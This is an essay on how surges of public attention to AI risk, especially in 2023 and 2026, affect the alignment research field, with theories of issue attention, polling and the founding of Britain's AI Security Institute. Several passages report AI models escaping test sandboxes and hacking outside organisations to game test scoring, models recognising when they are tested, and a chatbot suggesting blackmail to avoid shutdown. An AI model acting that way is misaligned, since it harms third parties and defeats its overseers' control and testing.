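# Public attention to AI risk and the alignment research community: what a surge does and whether it can be steered

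## The alignment research field and its surges of public attention

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. The field is small, and for long stretches hardly anyone outside it has noticed it. But several times since 2014, the dangers of AI have become a public issue, and politicians, journalists, funders and would-be researchers have turned to the few people already working on them. A surge of attention is a rise in media, public and political interest, over days or months, that is large relative to the previous level.

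### What alignment researchers do

The problem comes from the way developers train modern AI. A program adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's output scores well on some measure, and nobody designs the inner workings that result. The model may have learned what its developers wanted, or something else that scored just as well. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system but could be disastrous in one that can outthink the people checking it, and this worry got the field started. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as able as people across most intellectual work) as a threat to human existence. The field began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s.

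Alignment is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also covers the misuse of AI, the security of AI systems and a good deal of policy work. Most counts of researchers or papers cover AI safety as a whole, so they include many people and papers outside alignment.

Within alignment, interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes a text, look for patterns that go with a concept or a behaviour, and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Oversight researchers try to address this limit by having one model criticise another's work, or by splitting a long task into pieces that a person can check.

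Evaluation researchers test what a model can do, such as break into a computer, and what it does when nobody seems to be watching. Theory, much of it called agent foundations, is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Researchers in this area ask what it means for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions a system that pursues one would let somebody switch it off.

The mix of subjects in published safety papers changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work that tries to attack or constrain models (robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling) rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the change to the arrival of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and safeguard. These are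 shares, so a falling one need not mean fewer papers. The early shares may also rest on very few papers. The 2020 figures of 55.9% and 17.6% are what 19 and 6 papers out of 34 would give, and the paper warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers.

Researchers do this work in four kinds of organisation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from safety organisations that included companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta), nonprofits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. The companies matter more than their number suggests, because only they have full access to the most capable models.

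### How many of them there are

The best recent estimate of the field's size is about 1,100 full-time equivalents as of September 2025, from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the field talks. About 600 of them do technical work and about 500 do policy, governance, advocacy or similar work. Three years earlier, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, by the same author, put the total at about 400, of whom 300 were technical. For 2015 there is only the recollection of a commenter who was around at the time and guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI.

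The author listed every safety organisation that came up in a search, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output. The author describes the last step as an intuitive guess. The count leaves out university researchers who work on alignment but don't belong to a safety organisation. The post estimates 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had all gone up since the 2022 post, and inferred that the present figure might be too low by 50 to 100%.

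That inference is weaker than it looks, because the author had also changed the model in the meantime. The old model assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. The new one gives each organisation its current number of staff in every year since its founding, which raises the estimates for past years regardless of how many people worked there then. Still, the known gaps on the technical side mostly suggest an undercount, and between one and two thousand is probably a safer estimate than 1,100.

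The post reports slow growth until 2020, then fast growth on the technical side (about 21% a year over the whole period, on the fitted curve) and faster growth on the non-technical side from around 2023. But because the model assumes that each organisation's size is fixed at its founding, it can only register a surge through new organisations. If two hundred people had joined existing organisations in the months after ChatGPT came out, the model would have counted them from the years those organisations were founded.

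By any of these figures, the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, according to another comment on the post. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By the 2025 count of the field, they would need three or four flights, but she was writing mainly about the companies' own staff.

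### The surges from 2014 to 2024

The first surge began in 2014. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, had started to speak about the loss of human control in 2013, and in April 2014 he published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed within months. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Celebrated scientists, technology billionaires and the newspapers that quote them took notice, but machine-learning researchers, on the whole, did not. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The surge lasted about two years, and by its end the discussion had moved to less public settings. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the concern as questions researchers could test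 with experiments, and a leading conference in the field held its first workshop on the subject.

In spring 2022, alarm about AI stayed almost entirely inside the alignment community. Within about six weeks, OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions; Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3; and DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had written on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve alignment and might at least try to die with more dignity. Researchers and forum readers argued about this into the summer, but politicians and the general press took almost no part. It is hard to say when the episode ended, because the much larger surge of attention that followed ChatGPT's release overtook it that November.

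The surge began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which let anyone with a browser try a capable language model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. This time governments also acted. The high point came in a single week in the autumn, when the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI and the British government opened a two-day summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Columbia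 Journalism Review called it a big week for AI regulation, "or at least, the idea of it". The surge had lasted eleven months, from ChatGPT's release to the Bletchley Park summit.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, both resigned amid disputes over safety. Leike's post about it drew 6.1 million views, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, judges that much of the public saw the affair as an internal company story. In November, after Donald Trump's election victory, the AI policy newsletter Transformer relayed a report that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation was "likely dead", and noted that Ted Cruz, a severe critic of AI regulation, was about to take over the Senate Commerce Committee. Public attention remained low into 2026. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's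 safeguards team that February and warned that "the world is in peril", his post reached about a million views in two days, well short of Leike's total.

### July to November 2026

The surge of 2026 had more than one cause. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* described AI safety as rapidly gaining visibility in Washington after the release of two models with strong hacking abilities, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Separately, Americans had turned against data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies were building across the country. On 18 July, protesters gathered at 142 places in 42 states to complain about electricity bills, noise and water.

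Two days before those protests, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the attack came from its own models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had removed the guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, placed them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and set them a series of hacking tests. On one test, the models looked for existing solutions instead of working one out. Without being instructed to, they escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. On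 either account, the models pursued a score by a route their developers never intended, which is a problem alignment researchers study, and they did so in public and at a third party's expense.

Anthropic searched its records and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, in one case as early as April. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. By early August, still before the event that most people remember, members of the House had introduced two bipartisan bills, one to let the government suspend dangerous models and one to require developers to be able to shut theirs down.

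On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He was 27, British, and almost unknown even among people who worked on AI safety. He specialised in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which developers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code. He had done this work for three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI. In his post he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

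The next day Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. The interview was more measured than the post. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He also described a problem familiar to evaluation researchers, which is that models now recognise when someone is testing them and take it into account.

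The post had more than 115 million views by that Wednesday and, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, over 170 million a week later. X counts each display of a post as a view, so the number of people who saw it is smaller and unknown. Even so, the count is far higher than the 6.1 million for Leike, who made much the same argument. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings of this kind since 2023, most of them by more senior people, and attributes the difference largely to timing, because in 2023 and 2024 there was no public anger about AI for a resignation to connect with. Coxon had also asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice beforehand, and according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, they quickly amplified what he wrote. Critics took this as proof of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest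 companies. Coxon rejected even the label of whistleblower, saying he had only repeated in public what AI researchers say in private.

The audience was unlike that of any earlier surge. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Cruz, who had criticized regulation in 2024, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Some of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed his account.

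Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Trump replied that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found lawmakers of both parties floating proposals, but Congress could not act quickly because the House had just begun a seven-week recess.

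By the midterm elections in November, AI was a campaign issue, though not quite the issue Coxon had raised. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress. Two political funds with money from the technology industry had fought each other over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and counts Amodei among its funders, spent more than $63 million, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them stood in safe seats. Neither result is strong evidence of what voters think of alignment, because a voter who is angry about her electricity bill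 and one who fears extinction may well choose the same candidate.

It is still unclear how long the surge will last. The issue list of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* includes the start of a US–Chinese dialogue on AI in late September, a White House accord with six companies in October, and lawsuits over loss of control on 24 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's post. This is weak evidence about the public, because a newsletter devoted to AI safety would have something to report even in a quiet year. It does show that governments, companies and courts are still dealing with AI risk.

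Coxon's own career is a reason to be cautious about assuming that any of this leads to more or better alignment research. He read *Superintelligence* at school, during or soon after the first surge. He joined OpenAI in 2023, at the height of a later surge, through a residency for people who had never worked in AI. He chose to work on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and stayed with it when a friend argued that it might be dangerous for the world and that he should switch. Neither years of exposure to the idea of AI risk nor his friend's argument made him an alignment researcher. One career proves little, but a great many people first heard about AI risk in September 2026, and some of them will want to work on it. It remains unclear how their arrival will affect the research and the one or two thousand people already in the field, and whether anyone can influence which problems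 the newcomers take up.

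## How public attention to a risk rises and fades

How much the surge of September 2026 can do for alignment research depends partly on how long it lasts. Two theories of how such surges end are still widely used. Anthony Downs, an American economist, thought that public interest in a problem goes through a regular sequence of stages and fades largely on its own. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk thought that problems gain and lose attention because their advocates compete for limited space in newspapers, legislatures and other public forums. Neither theory was written about AI, but the surges of 2023 and 2026 offer a rough test of both.

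### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs wrote *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) soon after the first Earth Day, when American concern about pollution had grown much faster than pollution itself. He concluded that public alarm follows a five-stage cycle more than it follows real conditions. The stages vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage the harm already exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't. Then a dramatic series of events brings what Downs called alarmed discovery. The public is also very optimistic at this stage, because voters press politicians to claim that enough effort can solve any problem without reordering society. People then gradually learn that a solution would require sacrifices as well as money, because many problems come from arrangements that benefit somebody. Smog, for example, comes from cars that millions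 of people like to drive. Interest then declines. Downs describes some people as discouraged, others as so threatened by the subject that they stop thinking about it, and the rest as bored. By then some newer issue is usually going through its own alarmed discovery. In the post-problem stage, the older issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals. It is still better off than at the start, because the organisations and programmes that governments set up at the peak almost always survive.

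Downs expected this cycle for problems that meet three conditions: most people don't suffer from them, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Extinction from AI would harm everyone, but it fits the first condition because nobody has suffered from it yet, so nothing in daily life reminds people of it. It fits the second well, since many people like using chatbots and a few companies make a great deal of money from them. The third is more doubtful. Downs's example was the urban riots of the 1960s: when they were no longer on television, interest in their causes fell. But AI companies keep releasing new models, and some of those models keep doing alarming things. Job losses from AI could escape the cycle if most households felt them, because AI would then be more like the economy, which voters rarely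 forget.

The theory has a weak foundation. Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs built it on his impression of a single issue and measured nothing. They add that he never made clear whether people discover the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters a lot for a research field, which may get nothing from the attention if disillusion comes first, but may already have new institutes with staff and budgets if the government acts first.

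### The public arenas model

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, start from the premise that public attention is limited, and so is the room in each of the "arenas" where people present and debate problems. They call that room the arena's carrying capacity. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, gives examples: a newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much uncommitted money to give away. The research community is also an arena, so a problem can get a lot of attention on television and still get little from researchers.

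Maratea sets out five principles that determine which problems get attention in a public arena. Advocates have to present the problem dramatically, and they have to keep finding new angles because audiences tire of repetition. A problem also has a better chance if powerful political or economic interests take it up, if it suits the way the arena works, and if it relates to an existing cultural concern.

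People who make videos about AI risk have learned some of this by trial and error. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the YouTuber Drew Spartz recalls that his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration with an established YouTuber.

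When a problem gains attention in one arena, it tends to spread to others, and attention in each arena then reinforces attention in the rest. Hilgartner and Bosk expect limited capacity, competition and the need for fresh drama to check this growth. They also expect successive waves of problem definitions, as different groups compete to define the problem. At any time a few problems have "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because communities of professionals and activists keep them going, and most get hardly any. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes this three-level version from a 2015 paper by Geels and Penna. Alignment before 2023 was somewhere near the bottom of the middle group.

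Real events also affect public attention. Maratea draws on another sociologist, Sheldon Ungar, who argued that warnings do best when they "piggyback" on a dramatic event and that audiences lose interest once their worry about the event eases. Climate scientists got little public attention until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988.

Both theories describe public attention to a problem as brief, but they differ on what ends it. Downs thinks people turn away mainly because they have realized what a solution would demand of them. Hilgartner and Bosk think a problem loses attention when its advocates run out of new material or another problem displaces it, whether or not people have understood what solving it would take. Downs also treats the problem as roughly the same throughout, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk expect people to keep redefining it. If they are right, a research field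 could help bring an issue to public attention and then find that people had redefined it as something else.

Researchers have done little to test either mechanism. Nisbet (2006) notes that many studies have observed waves of media attention but few have specified or tested what drives them. The discussion of AI below compares two theories with two cases, one of which is still unfinished.

### How the surges of 2023 and 2026 fit

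The first half of Downs's account fits 2023 fairly well. A few experts had been alarmed for years before the release of GPT-4 and that spring's warnings drew the public's attention. The decline fits less well. Google searches for existential risk from AI jumped that spring and fell back in the months after, while governments were still preparing the measures they announced in the autumn. Nobody had yet asked the public to give anything up, so reluctance to make sacrifices can hardly explain the decline. Boredom and competition from other news are likelier explanations, which favours Hilgartner and Bosk's account. However, search data are a crude measure and don't show why people stopped searching.

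The public's interest peaked in the spring, and the governments' interest peaked about half a year later. Peters and Hogwood found the same order in their American data, where changes to federal organisations peaked during or just after the height of public concern.

In 2026 the spread was much faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is sympathetic to the people giving the warnings, relays an account by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of a meeting in Washington. Soares had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Their reaction fits Downs's description of alarmed discovery. The optimism Downs described also appeared at a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where one senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI systems to build their own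 successors. By Mowshowitz's account, the hearing got little coverage on X, probably because it was two and a half hours long.

The AI industry also helped make the issue prominent. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), industry-backed groups had by June spent a year raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate, and had made AI more visible to voters in the process. They later pulled back. The two largest networks of AI political funds spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an Intercept analysis of campaign records up to late October, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Downs's model does not easily account for opponents who draw more attention to an issue by fighting over it. Hilgartner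 and Bosk's model can explain this more easily because it includes competing promoters and feedback between arenas.

Their prediction about new definitions has also held up so far. In 2026 the public has argued about data centres, electricity bills, jobs, hacking and extinction, which have different victims and remedies. Only some of these issues require alignment research.

### What people think, and how much it matters to them

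Polls on AI can easily mislead because most measure opinion (what people think about an issue) rather than salience (how important they rate it against other issues). A voter may strongly favour regulating AI and never think about it in the voting booth.

Opinion had turned against AI before September. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. An analyst at Eurasia Group still expected AI to be "background music" in the elections, making people more anxious about prices and jobs without dominating the campaign on its own.

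The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, has found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). It wants to mobilise people, so it had some reason to look for the message that moves them most, but no obvious reason to understate the fear of extinction.

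Jacob Coxon then resigned. In September David Shor, a Democratic pollster, reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. His figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, showed that 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". But when asked where AI now ranked among the issues that matter to voters, Shor said it was 22nd out of 39, about level with crime.

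Shor's post, as quoted, gives no sample size, field dates or full question, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The 64% may also overstate concern, because someone who thinks extinction very improbable can still agree that it is somewhat likely that AI "could" pose a threat. The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. A week of extraordinary coverage had moved AI from somewhere low on the list to the middle.

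Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, found a similar pattern by another method. Pew asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the congressional elections. Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, but AI still ranked eleventh. It was called very important by 44%, far behind the economy at 84% but ahead of climate and environment, a much older cause, at 41%. The figure for AI was 54% among voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% among those who preferred Republicans.

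Pew also asked about data centres. Of all registered voters, 61% said they disliked political leaders who support building them nearby, and 8% said they liked such leaders. This was much more lopsided than any result on AI in general. Data centres are also something voters can see from the road. Even so, in late October, days before the vote, HR NEWS wrote that although polls showed broad wariness of AI, voters did not rank it high among the issues that would decide their votes.

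In polls, a majority now say that AI may threaten humanity, which would have been hard to imagine in 2014. But neither Shor's ranking nor Pew's separates fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills, so a politician can respond to voters' concern about AI without funding alignment research.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If attention is limited, one warning about AI may push out another. Many people made this argument in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called existential risk a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate over regulation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI systems, argued that playing down existing harms shifts money and legislators' attention away from them. This argument about carrying capacity may be right, but it isn't obvious that AI has a fixed share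 of public attention. Alarm about extinction could instead increase AI's share at the expense of unrelated subjects, and other worries about AI could then get more attention too.

The best direct test is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025), which reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall. In every condition, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, which agrees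 with Seismic's ranking.

This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about bias or lost jobs. It can't settle Buolamwini's version, because a committee that holds a hearing on rogue AI has less time for other issues, even though a survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading some headlines, not after months of coverage, and they included no editors, legislators or grantmakers who had to divide limited space, time or money. They also can't show whether a young researcher who might have studied bias went into alignment instead.

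Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner, but most of it supports the same conclusion. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, well after that spring's warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its largest earlier grant to the League had been $570,000 over five years. Google searches for critics of present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose after existential risk became news. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search,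 which is surely false.

The Bletchley Park summit is the best example on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That defence is reasonable, but a summit can hold only so many roundtables, so existential risk and present harms were competing for space in the same arena.

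There is little evidence that talk of extinction has crowded out public concern about present harms, and whether it has done so among funders and researchers is largely untested. In 2026 advocates of alignment had more reason to worry that present harms would crowd out extinction, since local anger about data centres was at least as strong among voters as fear of extinction.

### What remains after a peak

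Downs's most useful claim for a research field is that a problem never quite returns to obscurity. Peters and Hogwood tested this on the American government. They recorded all the foundings, replacements and abolitions of federal organisations that they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted these 2,071 events by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. For the areas that peaked in the middle of the period, where before and after could be compared, they report that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

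The figure is less solid than it sounds. It comes from five areas, and one of them, education, peaks in the 1970s in the paper's own table, so there is no later decade to compare. Housing did peak in the 1940s but is not among the five, and it saw no more activity per decade afterwards than in the 1930s. Founding or reorganising an agency also doesn't mean that anything was achieved. Still, defence, international affairs and welfare all show the pattern clearly.

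Peters and Hogwood also found that governments seldom leave the new organisations unchanged. Many of the later changes were what they call successions, in which a new body replaces an old one and deals with similar problems. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

The 2023 surge left something similar. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the most prominent product of the surge lasted less than fifteen months. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Both institutes survived, but their missions changed, and in 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

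People can also keep supporting action on a problem after they stop seeing it as a top concern. In the years after Earth Day, few Americans still named pollution when pollsters asked them for the country's biggest problems. But Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* found that support for environmental protection held up. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows watched press coverage of the environment go through two full cycles of discovery, exaggeration, backlash and neglect, and she expected the subject to attract attention again.

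In 2023 some people close to the alignment field feared that public warnings of extinction could be worse than neglect. If experts and politicians staked their reputations on these warnings and five or ten years passed without a disaster, the public might conclude that they had cried wolf and find a later warning harder to believe. Others answered that AI would keep causing strange and harmful events, so the early warnings would not look foolish. Three years later, the evidence favors the second group. Even Ted Cruz changed his mind within days of Coxon's post, and there is little sign that the earlier warnings had made people less willing to listen. The outcome might have been different without the break-in at Hugging Face.

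People and organisations may be the most important thing that remains after a surge. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had become convinced of the danger by reading Soares's book, and according to Mowshowitz this prepared him and others to react in 2026. The witnesses at the Senate hearing included the heads of METR and of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo's founders might well have started it in 2023 without the surge, and we can't tell from the counts of researchers how many other people the surge brought in. But senators who wanted to know why an AI system would break out of its test environment could ask people who studied the question full time.

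## How political attention becomes research money and institutions

The heads of METR and Apollo Research could answer senators' questions in the autumn of 2026 because funders had been paying their staff for years. Before a politician's alarm leads to money for research, the issue has to get onto the government's agenda, somebody has to have a workable proposal, a treasury or legislature has to provide the money, and an organisation has to exist that can spend it and hire people. Attention can fade at any of these steps.

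The American political scientist John Kingdon described the first two in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport in and around the federal government. He thought that people recognize problems, develop proposals and conduct politics mostly independently. A policy window is a short period when these three processes come together, often because of a crisis or a change of government, and advocates have a real chance of getting a proposal adopted. The proposal is often older than the problem, because officials under pressure have little time to design something new. Advocates therefore keep a proposal ready and present it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong.

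### How Britain built an institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a well-documented case of a surge turning into research jobs. It began, though, as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023, about a week before the open letter that called for a pause, and put up £100 million on 24 April. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers presented this mostly as an investment in growth. The taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, would build "sovereign" British capability and spend its money on infrastructure and on AI for public services. Ministers mentioned safety throughout, but largely as a way to make businesses and the public willing to adopt AI.

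Then, in May, Hinton left Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction was published. By 18 June, when the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair, safety research in the run-up to the Bletchley Park summit had become a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal and the money were there before the window opened, and the surge changed what they were for. Britain's speed is therefore a poor guide to how long a government without £100 million already set aside would need.

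The taskforce spent the summer hiring. When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), reported that its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Combined years are an odd measure, since ten people with five years each would reach 50, but the team included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years. The government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute in November, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

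The first announcement came between three and four months after ChatGPT's release. A budget came about six weeks later, a chair eight weeks after that, and a working team after another eleven weeks. The permanent institute followed two months later, and the staff reached thirty about six months after that.

Recruitment was a bigger obstacle than money. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* relays from Hogarth's second report that the hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay in machine learning had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. The taskforce had unusual political support, reporting directly to the prime minister with a senior Downing Street official as its director, but it still had to follow the Treasury's ordinary spending rules. Many of its early recruits had already been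 doing AI research elsewhere, some of it on safety, so a new institute with thirty researchers added fewer than thirty to the field.

Alignment was only part of the institute's job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it three functions in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information. Loss of control was one of four subjects for the early tests, alongside misuse, harm to society and the security of the systems. After the institute was renamed in February 2025, it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

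The AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research five months after taking a name that might have suggested less interest in alignment (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and reports the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. University researchers who didn't want to become civil servants therefore waited almost three years after the government's first £100 million for a grant from this fund.

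The AI Security Institute kept growing, and by June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. In July, ministers decided to move it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

### Money that was already on its way in 2026

Some of the largest sums for alignment research in 2026 had little to do with the surge. For example, the nonprofit Resolution, which started in June as Sequent, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a philanthropic organisation whose biggest donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

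In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders say that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power they need. They also say the grant was confirmed only six weeks after their first conversation with the funder. The announcement came in the week of 10 July, so that conversation must have taken place by about the end of May. Hugging Face didn't disclose the break-in until 16 July. Washington's growing interest in AI safety that spring may have contributed to the grant, but the break-in and Coxon's resignation did not.

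Resolution aims to give people good reasons, before anyone trains a superhuman system, to expect that it will be aligned. It plans to pursue several lines of mathematical theory and experiment at once and to automate much of the work with AI. Its founders argue that this requires a large organisation because automated research uses a lot of computing power, AI companies may refuse to share their best models with anyone who can't protect them, and one large organisation can raise money more easily than a dozen small ones.

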